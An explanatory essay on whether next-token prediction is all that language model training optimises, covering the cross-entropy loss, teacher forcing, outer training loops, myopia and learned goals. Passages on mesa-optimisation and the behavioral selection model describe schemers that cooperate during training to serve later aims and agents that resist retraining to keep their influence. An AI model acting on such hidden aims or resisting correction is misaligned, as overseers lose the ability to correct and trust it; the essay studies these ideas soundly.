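# Is next-token prediction the whole objective of language model training?

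## How next-token training works, and what "objective" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a unit of text, often a whole word but sometimes part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. To write an answer, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. GPT, Claude and Llama all generate text this way.

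How good the probabilities are depends on the network's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. Developers start with random weights and improve them by training. For most of that training, they repeatedly give the network real text, look up the probability it gave to the token that came next, and adjust the weights slightly so that this probability would have been higher. People disagree about whether this is all that training optimises, partly because they disagree about facts and partly because they use the word "objective" for several different things.

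### The loss on one sentence

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how the scoring works. If each word is one token and a special marker comes before the first word, the network makes four predictions, one for each word. The probabilities here are invented.

| Text so far | Token that came next | Probability the model gave it | Next-token loss |
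|---|---|---|---|
| (opening marker) | I | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The next-token loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability in the third column. A model that gave the true token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training works on the average, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, call the cross-entropy loss. For a text of $T$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$ and a model with weights $\theta$ it is

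$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

Here it comes to 2.53. Researchers also report this number as log-perplexity. Its exponential, the perplexity, is about 12.6, so the model's uncertainty was on average about the same as in a choice among twelve or thirteen equally likely tokens.

The formula uses only the probability of the true token. If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.02 after "I really like", its loss at that position would be the same whether it had expected "cake" or "gravel". It can learn that "cake" was the better guess only from other sentences.

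### From the loss to a change in the weights

The network's last layer produces a score for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns scores into probabilities: it raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. Write $z_v$ for the score of token $v$ and $p_v$ for its probability. The loss at one position is then

$$\ell = -z_{\text{true}} + \log \sum_u e^{z_u}.$$

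The gradient of this loss with respect to each score measures how fast the loss rises as that score rises. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) derives the gradient, which is the predicted probability minus 1 for the true token and the predicted probability itself for every other token.

Suppose only four tokens could follow "I really like", and the model gave "it" a probability of 0.50, "the" 0.30, "you" 0.18 and "chocolate" 0.02. The text continues with "chocolate". The gradient is −0.98 on the score of "chocolate", and +0.50, +0.30 and +0.18 on the others. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the score of "chocolate" rises sharply and the score of "it", the most probable wrong token, falls furthest. If we subtracted the gradient directly from the scores, the probability of "chocolate" would rise from 0.02 to about 0.07 and the loss at that position would fall from 3.91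 to 2.62. If the model had already given "chocolate" 0.98, the gradient on its score would have been only −0.02, which is why tokens that the model already predicts well hardly change it.

Real training adjusts the weights that produce the scores, and in far smaller steps. An algorithm called backpropagation carries the error back through the network, layer by layer, and calculates how much each weight contributed to it. *From Projection to Prediction* (2025) writes out the first stage. The error on each score, multiplied by that token's output weights and summed over the vocabulary, gives the gradient on the network's internal state at that position. The gradient on the output weights is a sum over every position of every text in the batch, the group of texts the network processes together. The token-level update from "chocolate" is therefore one term in a sum that may run over millions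 of tokens, and the terms can reinforce one another or cancel.

### Teacher forcing

Suppose that after "I really" the model gives "want" a probability of 0.45 and "like" 0.40, but the true next word is "like". The model still predicts the fourth word from "I really like", because training always supplies the true preceding text instead of the model's guesses. This is called teacher forcing. Since the whole text is known beforehand, the network can process all positions at once, with a mask that stops each position from using later ones.

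During generation, unlike in training, if the model draws "want", that token joins the text and every later token builds on it. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, insist on distinguishing the two because critics and defenders alike use "next-token prediction" for both. They define generation as sampling each token given the model's own earlier output, and teacher-forced training as searching for the weights that maximise the summed log-probability of the true tokens, each given the true tokens before it. Under teacher forcing, the model's predictions are scored but never become input.

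### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, applies the next-token loss to a large body of text. For example, Dolma, an open English dataset described in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, contains three trillion tokens of web pages, papers, code, books and social media. Predicting such text well requires knowledge as well as grammar. A model needs some arithmetic to complete "The square root of 4 is", one of the textbook's examples, and facts about authors or flowers to complete other sentences.

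Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into two stages. In instruction tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good responses, using the same cross-entropy loss as before. In the alignment stage, it trains on pairs of possible continuations, one of which people have usually marked as better. Reinforcement learning or a related method makes the better one more probable, scoring each continuation as a whole.

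People disagree about how much each training stage contributes to a finished model, but in two accounts from late 2026, pretraining contributes more. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes the many other methods in modern AI as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus.

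### Inner loop and outer loops

The inner loop of training is the cycle of predicting, computing the loss, adjusting the weights and taking the next batch. Outer loops are slower cycles around it that select or adjust learners, data or settings according to their results. For example, a team runs an outer loop when it trains several small models on different mixtures of text, then trains the large model on the mixture that gives the best results. Raschka mentions a routine case, working out how much code to include in the training mix. Outer loops also often produce the filters that score web pages for quality before training.

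An outer loop can have the same objective as the inner one. If the team picks its mixture by next-token loss on text that the models have not trained on, both loops reduce next-token loss. The objectives differ when the outer loop uses another measure, such as success at programming tasks or user ratings.

### Four senses of "objective"

In the plainest sense, "objective" means the written loss, which is the formula above. Anyone who has the weights and the text can compute it, and the result doesn't depend on how the weights were produced.

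In a second sense, the objective is whatever the gradient gives credit for. The gradient assigns credit or blame only along the chain of calculation that leads from the weights to the loss. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, the prediction of "chocolate" uses internal results that the network computed at "I" and at "really", so those earlier computations get credit for a later prediction. A programmer can block this credit by making the gradient calculation treat the earlier results as fixed numbers. The loss for any given weights and text stays the same, but the updates change, so two training runs with the same written loss can reward different computations.

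People also use "objective" for whatever explains why the weights ended up as they are. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, treats a trained model as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence what the model does. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads the training process to strengthen it. In the essay's main example, a coding agent trained with reinforcement learning, reward is the main thing that strengthens patterns. But the essay points out that reward doesn't explain all of the selection, because developers also compare versions on tests held back from training and drop the ones that do badly. For the same reason, loss doesn't explain all of the selection of a pretrained model.

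The last sense is a learned goal, an aim represented inside the trained model that guides its behaviour. The standard treatment, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. It calls a system an optimiser only if the system searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented within it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because the designer did the searching for a shape that would keep water in the bottle. The base objective is the criterion by which training selects among models. If training produces a model that is itself an optimiser, the objective inside that model is called the mesa-objective (from the Greek for "below", as the counterpart of "meta"). Nobody writes the mesa-objective down,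 and a trained model may not have one. If it does, the mesa-objective can differ from the base objective, which Hubinger and colleagues illustrate with evolution. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but some humans decide not to have children.

When would training produce an internal optimiser at all? Hubinger and colleagues give a toy model. Let the environment contain $N$ kinds of situation, each of which calls for its own way of acting. Training has $P$ bits of selection to spend, where one bit halves the set of candidates. Building a model that can do $x$ bits of searching by itself costs $f(x)$ of them. Training must spread the remainder over all $N$ situations, while the model can direct its own search at whichever one it faces, so each situation receives

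$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits. Say that each bit of internal search costs ten bits of training, so $f(x) = 10x$. The expression becomes $P/N + x(1 - 10/N)$. With fewer than ten kinds of situation, internal search is a waste. With more than ten, training should buy as much of it as it can. Web text contains vastly more than ten kinds of situation, and people with aims of their own wrote much of it, which Hubinger and colleagues name as a further pull towards internal search. Against this, a transformer does a limited amount of work per token, and they expect pressure on computing time to favour stored rules of thumb. They concede that the model rests on many questionable simplifications. It makes learned goals in a text predictor plausible and says little about how common they are.

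Behaviour alone rarely shows what a system's objective is, either. An observer can describe any system as if it were maximising something. Hubinger and colleagues call this the behavioral objective, and note that even a bottle cap has one, which is to behave like a bottle cap. Good behaviour in training can also come from different motives. In the coding-agent case, *The behavioral selection model* lists three agents that could score equally well: one that wants reward, one that wants something much later and cooperates in order to survive training, and one with a patchwork of narrow habits. The difference matters because, as the follow-up essay *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses, near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment.

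An example from Hubinger and colleagues, with two additions, distinguishes all four senses. An agent learns to find its way through mazes in which every door happens to be red. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. The first addition is that the agent can drop crumbs, which do nothing in the present maze but make the next one easier. The second is that the developers train twenty such agents and keep the one with the most successes over the whole run.

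The written objective is to reach the door. The developers compute the gradient separately for each maze, so it credits whatever brought the agent to the door in that maze. Steering towards red things gets as much credit as steering towards doors. Dropping crumbs gets none, because it helps in the next maze, where other actions get the credit. But an agent that happens to drop crumbs will tend to succeed more often, so choosing among the twenty agents favours the habit even though no update rewarded it. Explaining the crumbs therefore requires the selection history. The surviving agent may have learned the goal of reaching something red, in which case it would walk to the boxes in a maze with blue doors and red boxes.

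### Three kinds of short-sightedness

Safety researchers often ask whether language models are "myopic", hoping that a short-sighted system would not scheme to achieve long-term goals. They have used the word for three properties that can occur separately.

Next-token training does not push a system to ignore the future, though a system may still fail to think about it at all. For example, when a system predicts the next move in the record of a chess game between strong players, working out how the opponent could reply helps it predict that move.

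A predictor may reason about the future without placing any value on later accuracy. For example, it might analyse a chess game ten moves deep, but only to get the current token right. It would never give up accuracy or spend effort now to do better on a later token.

A system may instead be consequence-blind, meaning that it ignores the effects of its own predictions. If such a model could steer a text into a repetitive phrase that made every later token easy to guess, it would still give the phrase only the probability that it would really come next. This property is easily confused with indifference to later accuracy. A model can value accuracy on later tokens that are already fixed, and prepare for them, without any tendency to make later tokens easier to predict. In training, consequence-blindness means that a prediction earns no credit for its effects on later text or later data, as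 one would expect where the text exists before the model predicts anything.

Each of the three can describe either the training process or the resulting model, and the two need not match. Training that ignores the consequences of a model's predictions could in principle produce a model with a learned goal about the future, just as rewarding an agent for reaching doors can teach it to look for red things instead.

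One side of the dispute holds that the next-token loss and its gradient completely describe what language model training optimises. The other holds that training in effect optimises a higher-order objective that does not appear in the loss, because longer feedback loops determine which token-level updates last. On this view, the loops run through whole texts, training runs, the choice of data, reinforcement learning and later generations of models.

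## The case that the objective is only next-token prediction

### Predicting without acting

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, invented many of the main methods of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get more reward. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton*, that large language models have no goals. When Patel answered that their goal is next-token prediction, Sutton replied, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world."

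Sutton adopts the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. On this view, a goal is something a system can bring about through its actions. A predictor has no influence on the tokens it receives, just as a forecaster has none on the weather, so even perfect prediction doesn't achieve a goal in this sense.

Sutton also argues that language models lack ground truth about the effects of acting. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so a learner can test a belief about what to do by acting on it. Pretraining only shows the model situations and what a person did in them. Once the model is finished, its weights don't change even if a user's reply is unlike anything it would have predicted. Patel objected that a model trained on next-token prediction does predict what comes next and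 update on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world does in response.

A model can predict an outcome correctly without learning what causes it. Suppose doctors give a strong drug mostly to their sickest patients, so that patients who receive it die more often than the others. A model trained on the hospital's records will correctly predict more deaths after a prescription, but it can't learn from those records alone whether the drug saves lives. Someone would have to give the drug to patients chosen at random and see what happened.

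The written record contains a good deal of ground truth about actions, even if Sutton is right that nothing in the pretraining objective refers to anything beyond the text. It includes reports of randomised drug trials, programs with the error messages they produced, and conversations with the replies that people actually gave. When a model predicts the wrong reply in a stored conversation, the loss corrects it. Pretraining lacks only the results of the model's own actions, and reinforcement learning can supply those. In the interview, Sutton conceded that a model can have the goal of finding a proof in mathematics, and that developers in some way give it that goal, though he thinks the physical world is different because a system has to learn the consequences there. His concession seems to extend to any task with a checkable result, such as writing a program that must pass tests. Patel's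 broader reply, that imitation can be the starting point for learning from experience, is part of the case for longer loops. Sutton's argument is therefore strong for pretraining but much weaker for a model that has been through reinforcement learning.

### A prediction cannot change fixed text

The second argument is a short proof that pretraining on fixed text is consequence-blind, meaning that it doesn't reward a model for how its predictions could affect later text. Suppose that at some point in the training text the next token is A in 60% of cases and B in 40%. The token after A is always the same, while the token after B is one of eight, all equally likely. If the model could make the text continue with A more often, the following token would be easier to predict. But the text is fixed, so training doesn't favour a model that gives A more than its 60% probability.

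Suppose one model gives A its true probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.9. Both predict the following token as well as possible. The losses are averages over the training text, in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Probability given to A | Loss at the first position | Loss at the second position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.832 | 1.505 |
| 0.9 | 0.984 | 0.832 | 1.816 |

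The first model's loss at the first position is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4, or 0.673 nats, and the second model's is −0.6 ln 0.9 − 0.4 ln 0.1, or 0.984. At the second position, both models have a loss of zero after A and ln 8, or 2.079, after B. The text continues with B in 40% of cases whatever either model predicted, so both average 0.4 × 2.079 = 0.832. The second model's total loss is therefore 0.311 nats higher, because favoring A raises its loss at the first position without lowering it at the second.

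The same holds for any number of tokens. Let $r_v$ be the real frequency of token $v$ in some context and $p_v$ the probability the model gives it. The average loss in that context splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_v r_v \ln p_v = -\sum_v r_v \ln r_v + \sum_v r_v \ln\frac{r_v}{p_v}.$$

The first part depends only on the text. Because $\ln x \le x-1$ for every positive $x$, the sum $\sum_v r_v \ln(p_v/r_v)$ is at most $\sum_v (p_v - r_v)$, which is zero since both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The second part is the negative of the first of these sums, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when every $p_v$ equals $r_v$. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score only by reporting the true probabilities.

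The loss for a whole text adds up such terms over all its positions. How often each context occurs depends on the text alone, so no prediction can make a difficult context rarer. The gradient has the same limit. Write $\ell_\theta(x)$ for the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on a text $x$. If the texts come from a fixed collection $D$, the gradient of the average loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\ell_\theta(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\nabla_\theta \ell_\theta(x)].$$

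If the model wrote the texts itself, so that they came from its own distribution $p_\theta$, a second term would appear:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[\ell_\theta(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[\nabla_\theta \ell_\theta(x) + \ell_\theta(x)\,\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(x)].$$

The added term rewards a model for making low-loss texts more likely, which would reverse the result in the example. If each model were scored on words drawn from its own predictions, the model that gives A a probability of 0.9 would have a total loss of 0.533, the accurate model would have 1.505, and a model that gave A a probability of 1 would have zero.

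The proof assumes that the model can set its prediction in each context separately, but a real network uses the same weights in every context. It may therefore have to give up some accuracy in one context to gain it in another, or compute something at one token that helps it predict later ones. Neither effect steers the text towards tokens that are easier to predict.

A better reply is to question the premise that the text doesn't depend on the model. The premise holds for one pretraining run on text collected beforehand, but it fails in reinforcement learning, where the model writes the text that is scored, and it weakens when developers train on model-written text. The proof also covers only contexts that occur in training. A long answer can drift into contexts unlike anything in the training text, where the loss has never penalised steering. The proof therefore establishes what pretraining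 rewards but doesn't settle what a trained model does with its own text.

### Errors that follow the statistics of text

If next-token prediction shaped a model, its mistakes should reflect how common words and tasks are in the training text, even where this is irrelevant to the right answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression*. (Autoregression means predicting each token from the ones before it.) They borrowed their method from cognitive science, where researchers often explain an animal's abilities by the problems it had to solve. To explain a language model's abilities, they considered its training task, training text and architecture.

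Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. Decoding it is mechanical, so the plausibility of the message shouldn't matter. McCoy and colleagues explain why it might matter anyway with Bayes' rule, by which the probability of an answer given the input is proportional to

$$P(\text{input}\mid\text{answer})\,P(\text{answer}).$$

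The first factor measures how well the answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how common the answer is as a piece of text. With perfect decoding, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second has no effect. With imperfect decoding, the second factor can decide the result. In one test, the correct message ended "a bridge of their owl", but GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coded letters fitted "owl" ten times better but "own" was a thousand times more common after those words. The product of the two factors would then be a hundred times larger for "own".

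To vary how probable the answer was, the researchers took sentences from a news site, made a second set by replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and made a third by shuffling the words of those sentences. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. It correctly reversed a list of words 97% of the time when the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% of the time when the result was a jumble.

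They also compared common tasks with rare ones of similar difficulty, using large collections of web text to estimate how common each task was. GPT-4's accuracy was as follows.

| Task | First version | Accuracy | Second version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | shift of 1 (common) | 82% | shift of 2 (rare) | 2% |
| Form an acronym | from first letters (common) | 76% | from second letters (rare) | 3% |
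| Sort words | alphabetical order (common) | 80% | reverse order (rare) | 32% |
| Sort numbers | ascending order (common) | 82% | descending order (common) | 80% |

Web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 did about equally well on both (last row), so sorting backwards isn't hard in itself. With ciphers it could barely decode, GPT-4 tended to produce famous text instead. For example, it decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities as "To be or not to be".

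The published version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and found broadly the same pattern, with exceptions. For example, Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts well, which suggests it had learned a more general method. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy on ciphers, but both effects remained. McCoy and colleagues chose tasks they expected models to fail, and claim only that some cases are harder than others.

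These results no longer describe what models can do. The first sign of change came from o1, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. McCoy and colleagues found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) that o1's accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable, but that it did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones. It scored 100% on acronyms made from first letters and 99.9% on those made from second letters, though it used far more reasoning tokens on the second-letter version. The gap between common and rare tasks returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for instance by having o1 sort lists of words that all began with "i". They concluded that an explanation of a model has to account for every kind of optimisation that developers applied to it, of which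 next-token prediction is only one.

Newer tests show a related weakness when models answer without extended reasoning. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 well-known riddles and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which needs no trick to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, got 84.9% of the originals right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A hundred people got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones right. To measure memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of each original and asked for the rest. Models did better on the riddles they had memorised more closely, and worse on the altered versions of those riddles. This is what one would expect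 if familiar wording made models more likely to give the familiar answer.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) adds evidence that the wording causes the errors. Its researchers altered famous puzzles to make them trivial, and every model improved when they also changed the setting so that the text no longer resembled the original. Reasoning models such as o3 did better on the trivial puzzles than the other models.

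By late 2026 the best models had little trouble with short text tasks like those in the original study. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 elementary tasks, including editing strings, sorting and counting. The top five were right in 96% to 98% of single attempts, but when given sixteen attempts across four versions of a task, they got all sixteen right 85.8% of the time on average. Across the exam, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much more with text and symbols than with images. The exam groups tasks by skill, not by how common they are, so it can't show whether the original study's effects have gone, though the top models' high accuracy leaves little room for them on short text tasks.

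Those comparisons rely on models whose training text outsiders can only estimate, so controlled training runs give firmer evidence that the text itself matters. In *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), researchers inserted examples of a special task into pretraining data at frequencies they chose. Larger models learned rare tasks that smaller ones did not, which supports the original explanation and gives a reason to expect the effect to fade as models grow.

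Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, went further and predicted test results from word counts. They measured how closely the word frequencies in a training collection matched those in a set of tests, which requires no language model. They then trained models of 1.34 billion weights from scratch, each on 70 billion tokens, using the best-matching 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the documents. In one of the two collections, accuracy on the seven target tests rose almost linearly with the match, by about 14 percentage points per bit. Accuracy on four other tests showed no such trend. The result is striking but narrow, because the models were small and the tests were mostly scored by which answer the model gave the highest probability, a measure very close to the training loss.

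This evidence shows that the training text affects a model's behaviour in ways people can predict in advance, but it doesn't single out next-token prediction as the cause. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models the distribution of text would probably favour high-probability sentences, and that any statistical learner would probably do better on common tasks. A model trained to score whole sentences at once should make many of the same errors. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the loss was the same throughout, and the results differed because of the choice of documents. People who believe in longer loops count that choice as one of them.

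### The argument from parsimony

The three arguments all require that higher objectives help explain training if we are to talk about them at all. Suppose someone fixes the loss, the training text and its order, the architecture, the rule for updating weights and the random starting weights. The training program then computes the final weights without referring to coherent essays, useful answers or the success of later models. A higher-order objective therefore can't be an additional cause. At best it is another description of the same process, and almost anything can be described as having an objective, including a bottle cap.

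Someone who believes in higher-order objectives has to predict something about training or the finished model that we wouldn't expect from the loss, the data and the architecture. Coherent essays don't meet this requirement, because people wrote coherent essays in the training text and a good predictor of that text would write them too. One candidate would be a case in which many sets of weights have the same next-token loss, but training regularly arrives at those that produce better whole texts. Even then, a defender of the narrow view could look for the cause in the architecture or the update rule.

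This demand is fair, and it rules out many imprecise claims. But a complete account of the details doesn't make a broader description useless. Physics could in principle account for every moth that a bird catches or misses on a soot-covered tree, but "dark moths survive better here" still predicts the colour of the next generation, using far less information. McCoy and colleagues also relied on a broad description when they predicted GPT-4's errors from the problem it was trained to solve, rather than calculating them from its weights. Someone who accepts their explanation can't reject a higher-order one merely because the computation can be fully described without it.

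The demand also takes the data as given. Suppose a team uses small models every month to pick the best mixture of text for programming. The loss, the mixture and the architecture explain the result of any one run. But to predict that next month's mixture will contain more of whatever text improves programming, we need to know the team's selection rule. A defender of the narrow view can reply that programming ability is the team's objective, not the objective of training. This reasonably describes a single run, but it is harder to maintain when a program chooses the data automatically during training.

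## The case that a longer learning loop sets the objective

### Levels of optimisation

In 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, a small 2019 model that had only been pretrained. The model continued the sentence with invented history. On the web, a fragment like that usually leads to more text about the president and rarely to a name. Chatbots answer the question because developers have trained them further. Piper therefore argued in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* that calling them next-token predictors misleads people. One reader disagreed: "All LLMs in all stages of production are next token predictors." The reader held that later training only shifts the predictions.

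Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered objections of this kind in February 2026 in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He thinks they confuse levels of optimisation. Evolution selected human genomes for survival and reproduction, but a genome is too small to store the vocabulary of a native language or a particular mother's face, so evolution produced brains that learn. Alexander thinks their most powerful learning method is predictive coding, a neuroscience theory in which the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. On this view, a child learns to add partly because adding helps the child predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is".

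In Alexander's account of AI, companies take the place of evolution, and next-token prediction takes the place of predicting the senses. A person doing a sum thinks about carrying the one, not about reproduction or predicting a teacher. Alexander expects the same of a language model, and his evidence is a study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. To do this, Claude has to track how many characters the line already contains. It represents the count as a point on a twisted curve in six dimensions, and rotates the curve to compare the count with the expected length of the line. A separate internal feature for every count would take about a hundred features, and a single number would be too imprecise. The task is pure next-token prediction, but Claude's method is nothing like looking up which token usually follows another.

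This is a good answer to someone who thinks a predictor can contain only word statistics. It doesn't refute the narrow view of the objective, because people who hold that view can agree that minimising next-token loss builds complex mechanisms inside the model. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten noted that the essay only removes "just a next-token predictor" as an argument, and leaves open whether models are intelligent. The essay also leaves open whether the companies' level changes what training optimises. Alexander includes the companies in his scheme, with profit as their aim, but most of his argument is about what prediction builds inside the model.

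### Episodes one token long

Dwarkesh Patel addressed the objective more directly in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025), written after his conversation with Sutton. Sutton treats imitation and reinforcement learning as different kinds of learning. Patel replied that imitation is reinforcement learning with a very short horizon: "The episode is a token long." An episode is one complete attempt at a task, such as a game of chess, for which the learner gets a reward. As Patel describes pretraining, the model guesses the next token and gets a reward that depends on how well it predicted the true one.

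Whether the two are exactly the same depends on the reward. Let $p$ be the probability the model gives to the true token. If the reward is $\ln p$, maximising it is the same thing as minimising the next-token loss. But suppose the model has to pick one token, and gets 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Its average reward is then $p$, and the gradient is

$$\nabla p = p\,\nabla \ln p,$$

which is the ordinary next-token gradient multiplied by $p$. For "chocolate", with a probability of 0.02, the update would be fifty times smaller. The best strategy changes as well. Where the text continues with A 60% of the time and B 40%, always picking A wins 60% of the time, while drawing A and B at their true rates wins only 52%. The logarithmic reward favours the true rates.

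Patel's description is therefore correct for the logarithmic reward, but it doesn't lengthen the loop. Each episode lasts one token and ends before the prediction can affect anything, and the next episode starts from the true text. This is the shortest possible loop, and it is already part of the narrow view of pretraining.

The description is more useful for putting both kinds of training on one scale. Developers can lengthen the episode, and in reinforcement learning on programming or mathematics a single episode may run to tens of thousands of tokens. The model learns slowly from the longer loop. Patel estimates that it gets roughly one bit of information per episode, since it may learn only whether it succeeded, whereas pretraining on a text of that length corrects tens of thousands of predictions. He also imagines a design in which the model could choose to train itself on material it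 has come across, with reinforcement learning rewarding it for problems it could then solve. The inner updates might still use the next-token loss, but the reward would shape when the model used that loss and on what material. Patel doesn't know how well this would work, but the design clearly illustrates what people mean when they say that a longer loop governs a shorter one.

### The loops in order of length

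| Loop | One turn | What decides which changes last |
|---|---|---|
| Token | One prediction | The probability of the true token |
| Text | One stretch of training text | The sum of its token losses, with credit for earlier computations that helped later predictions |
| Episode | One answer or task in reinforcement learning | A reward for the result |
| Training run | Weeks or months of updates | Whether later updates strengthen a change or undo it |
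| Choice of data and versions | One or more runs | Developers' tests, user ratings and sales |
| Generations | One model helping to build the next | All of these, plus whatever the new model inherits |

The outer loops can have purposes that the inner ones lack. Anthropic acknowledges in a post on its Alignment Science Blog that developers don't ultimately want predictive models. They pretrain on prediction because predicting accurately requires a model to learn rich cognitive patterns.

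*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes three ways AI systems can improve over generations, which is the longest loop. Developers can select among existing variants, which the paper compares to Darwin's natural selection. They can also pass on what one model learned to its successors, which resembles Lamarck's idea that parents hand down abilities they acquired during life. In the third way, which the paper calls agent-directed evolution, an AI agent controls how to divide effort in the search for improvements. Biological evolution works mostly by natural selection, while AI development can combine all three.

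### Three strengths of the thesis

People who say that training "really" optimises something longer than a token can mean three claims of very different strength.

The weak claim is that the token loss is equivalent to a loss on whole texts. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) points out that generating token by token is statistically equivalent to generating a whole document. The token losses of a text also add up to the loss on the text. Someone who holds only this claim predicts nothing that a holder of the narrow view wouldn't. For example, both expect a model with a perfect next-token loss to write perfectly typical essays.

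The middle claim is that training favours updates that help across many tokens and tasks. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* says in passing that training on a text strengthens both the exact sequence of tokens and the general heuristics that would have predicted it, and that the heuristics gain more overall because they apply more widely. Suppose a heuristic helps at one token in a hundred and a memorised phrase at one in a million. The heuristic is then strengthened ten thousand times as often, so even if each update strengthens it a hundred times less, it gains a hundred times as much in total. If the claim is right, models will rely increasingly on general patterns as they grow, and these patterns will survive training on new material better than narrow ones.

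A defender of the narrow view can accept that arithmetic too, since a sum of token losses already favours whatever lowers many of its terms. The middle claim adds something only if training favours general patterns more than their effect on the summed loss would predict, for instance if it regularly produced the more general of two solutions with equal loss.

The strong claim is that outer loops give the model long-run aims that the token loss does not contain. *The behavioral selection model* makes definite predictions about this, mostly for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Suppose developers offer an agent a high reward for doing something harmful, and plan to retrain any agent that accepts. An agent that wants reward will accept, even if it knows it will be retrained. An agent that wants to keep its influence after training will refuse, because it would lose that influence by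 accepting. A schemer, the essay's term for an agent that cooperates in training to serve some much later aim, might refuse for the same reason. Selection over a longer period can explain these refusals, which reward in the current episode can't explain by itself.

For now, the strong claim is a set of conditional predictions, and the same essay also describes how it could fail. If developers use only a handful of reward functions, one narrow motivation for each may be enough, and the result is a patchwork of motivations with no long-run aim. More varied training would favour motivations that work everywhere. A commenter on *Physics of RL*, a post on toy models of how reward-seeking emerges, adds that for this to happen, what the agent learns in one environment has to carry over to others. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that this model omits or simplifies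 some routes to a motivation, and that one of these omissions might be the dominant cause.

### Function by selection history

Some philosophers defend a longer objective by asking what language models are for, drawing on a theory from biology that explains a part's function by its history. Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander tied this explanation to selection. Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) defines a trait's proper function as the effect for which natural selection selected it. Hearts pump blood and make a beating sound, but only the pumping helped ancestors survive and so explains why animals have hearts.

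Justin Garson, who defends a broader version of the theory, stresses that a trait's history alone determines its function, while its present condition determines whether it can perform that function. A heart in cardiac arrest still has the function of pumping blood. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) explains how Millikan applies the idea to language. On her view, a word keeps the function its history of use gave it even when it fails to work. Functions can also change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of penguins, whose flippers no longer have the function of flight although their ancestors' wings did. Some versions of the theory therefore count only recent selection.

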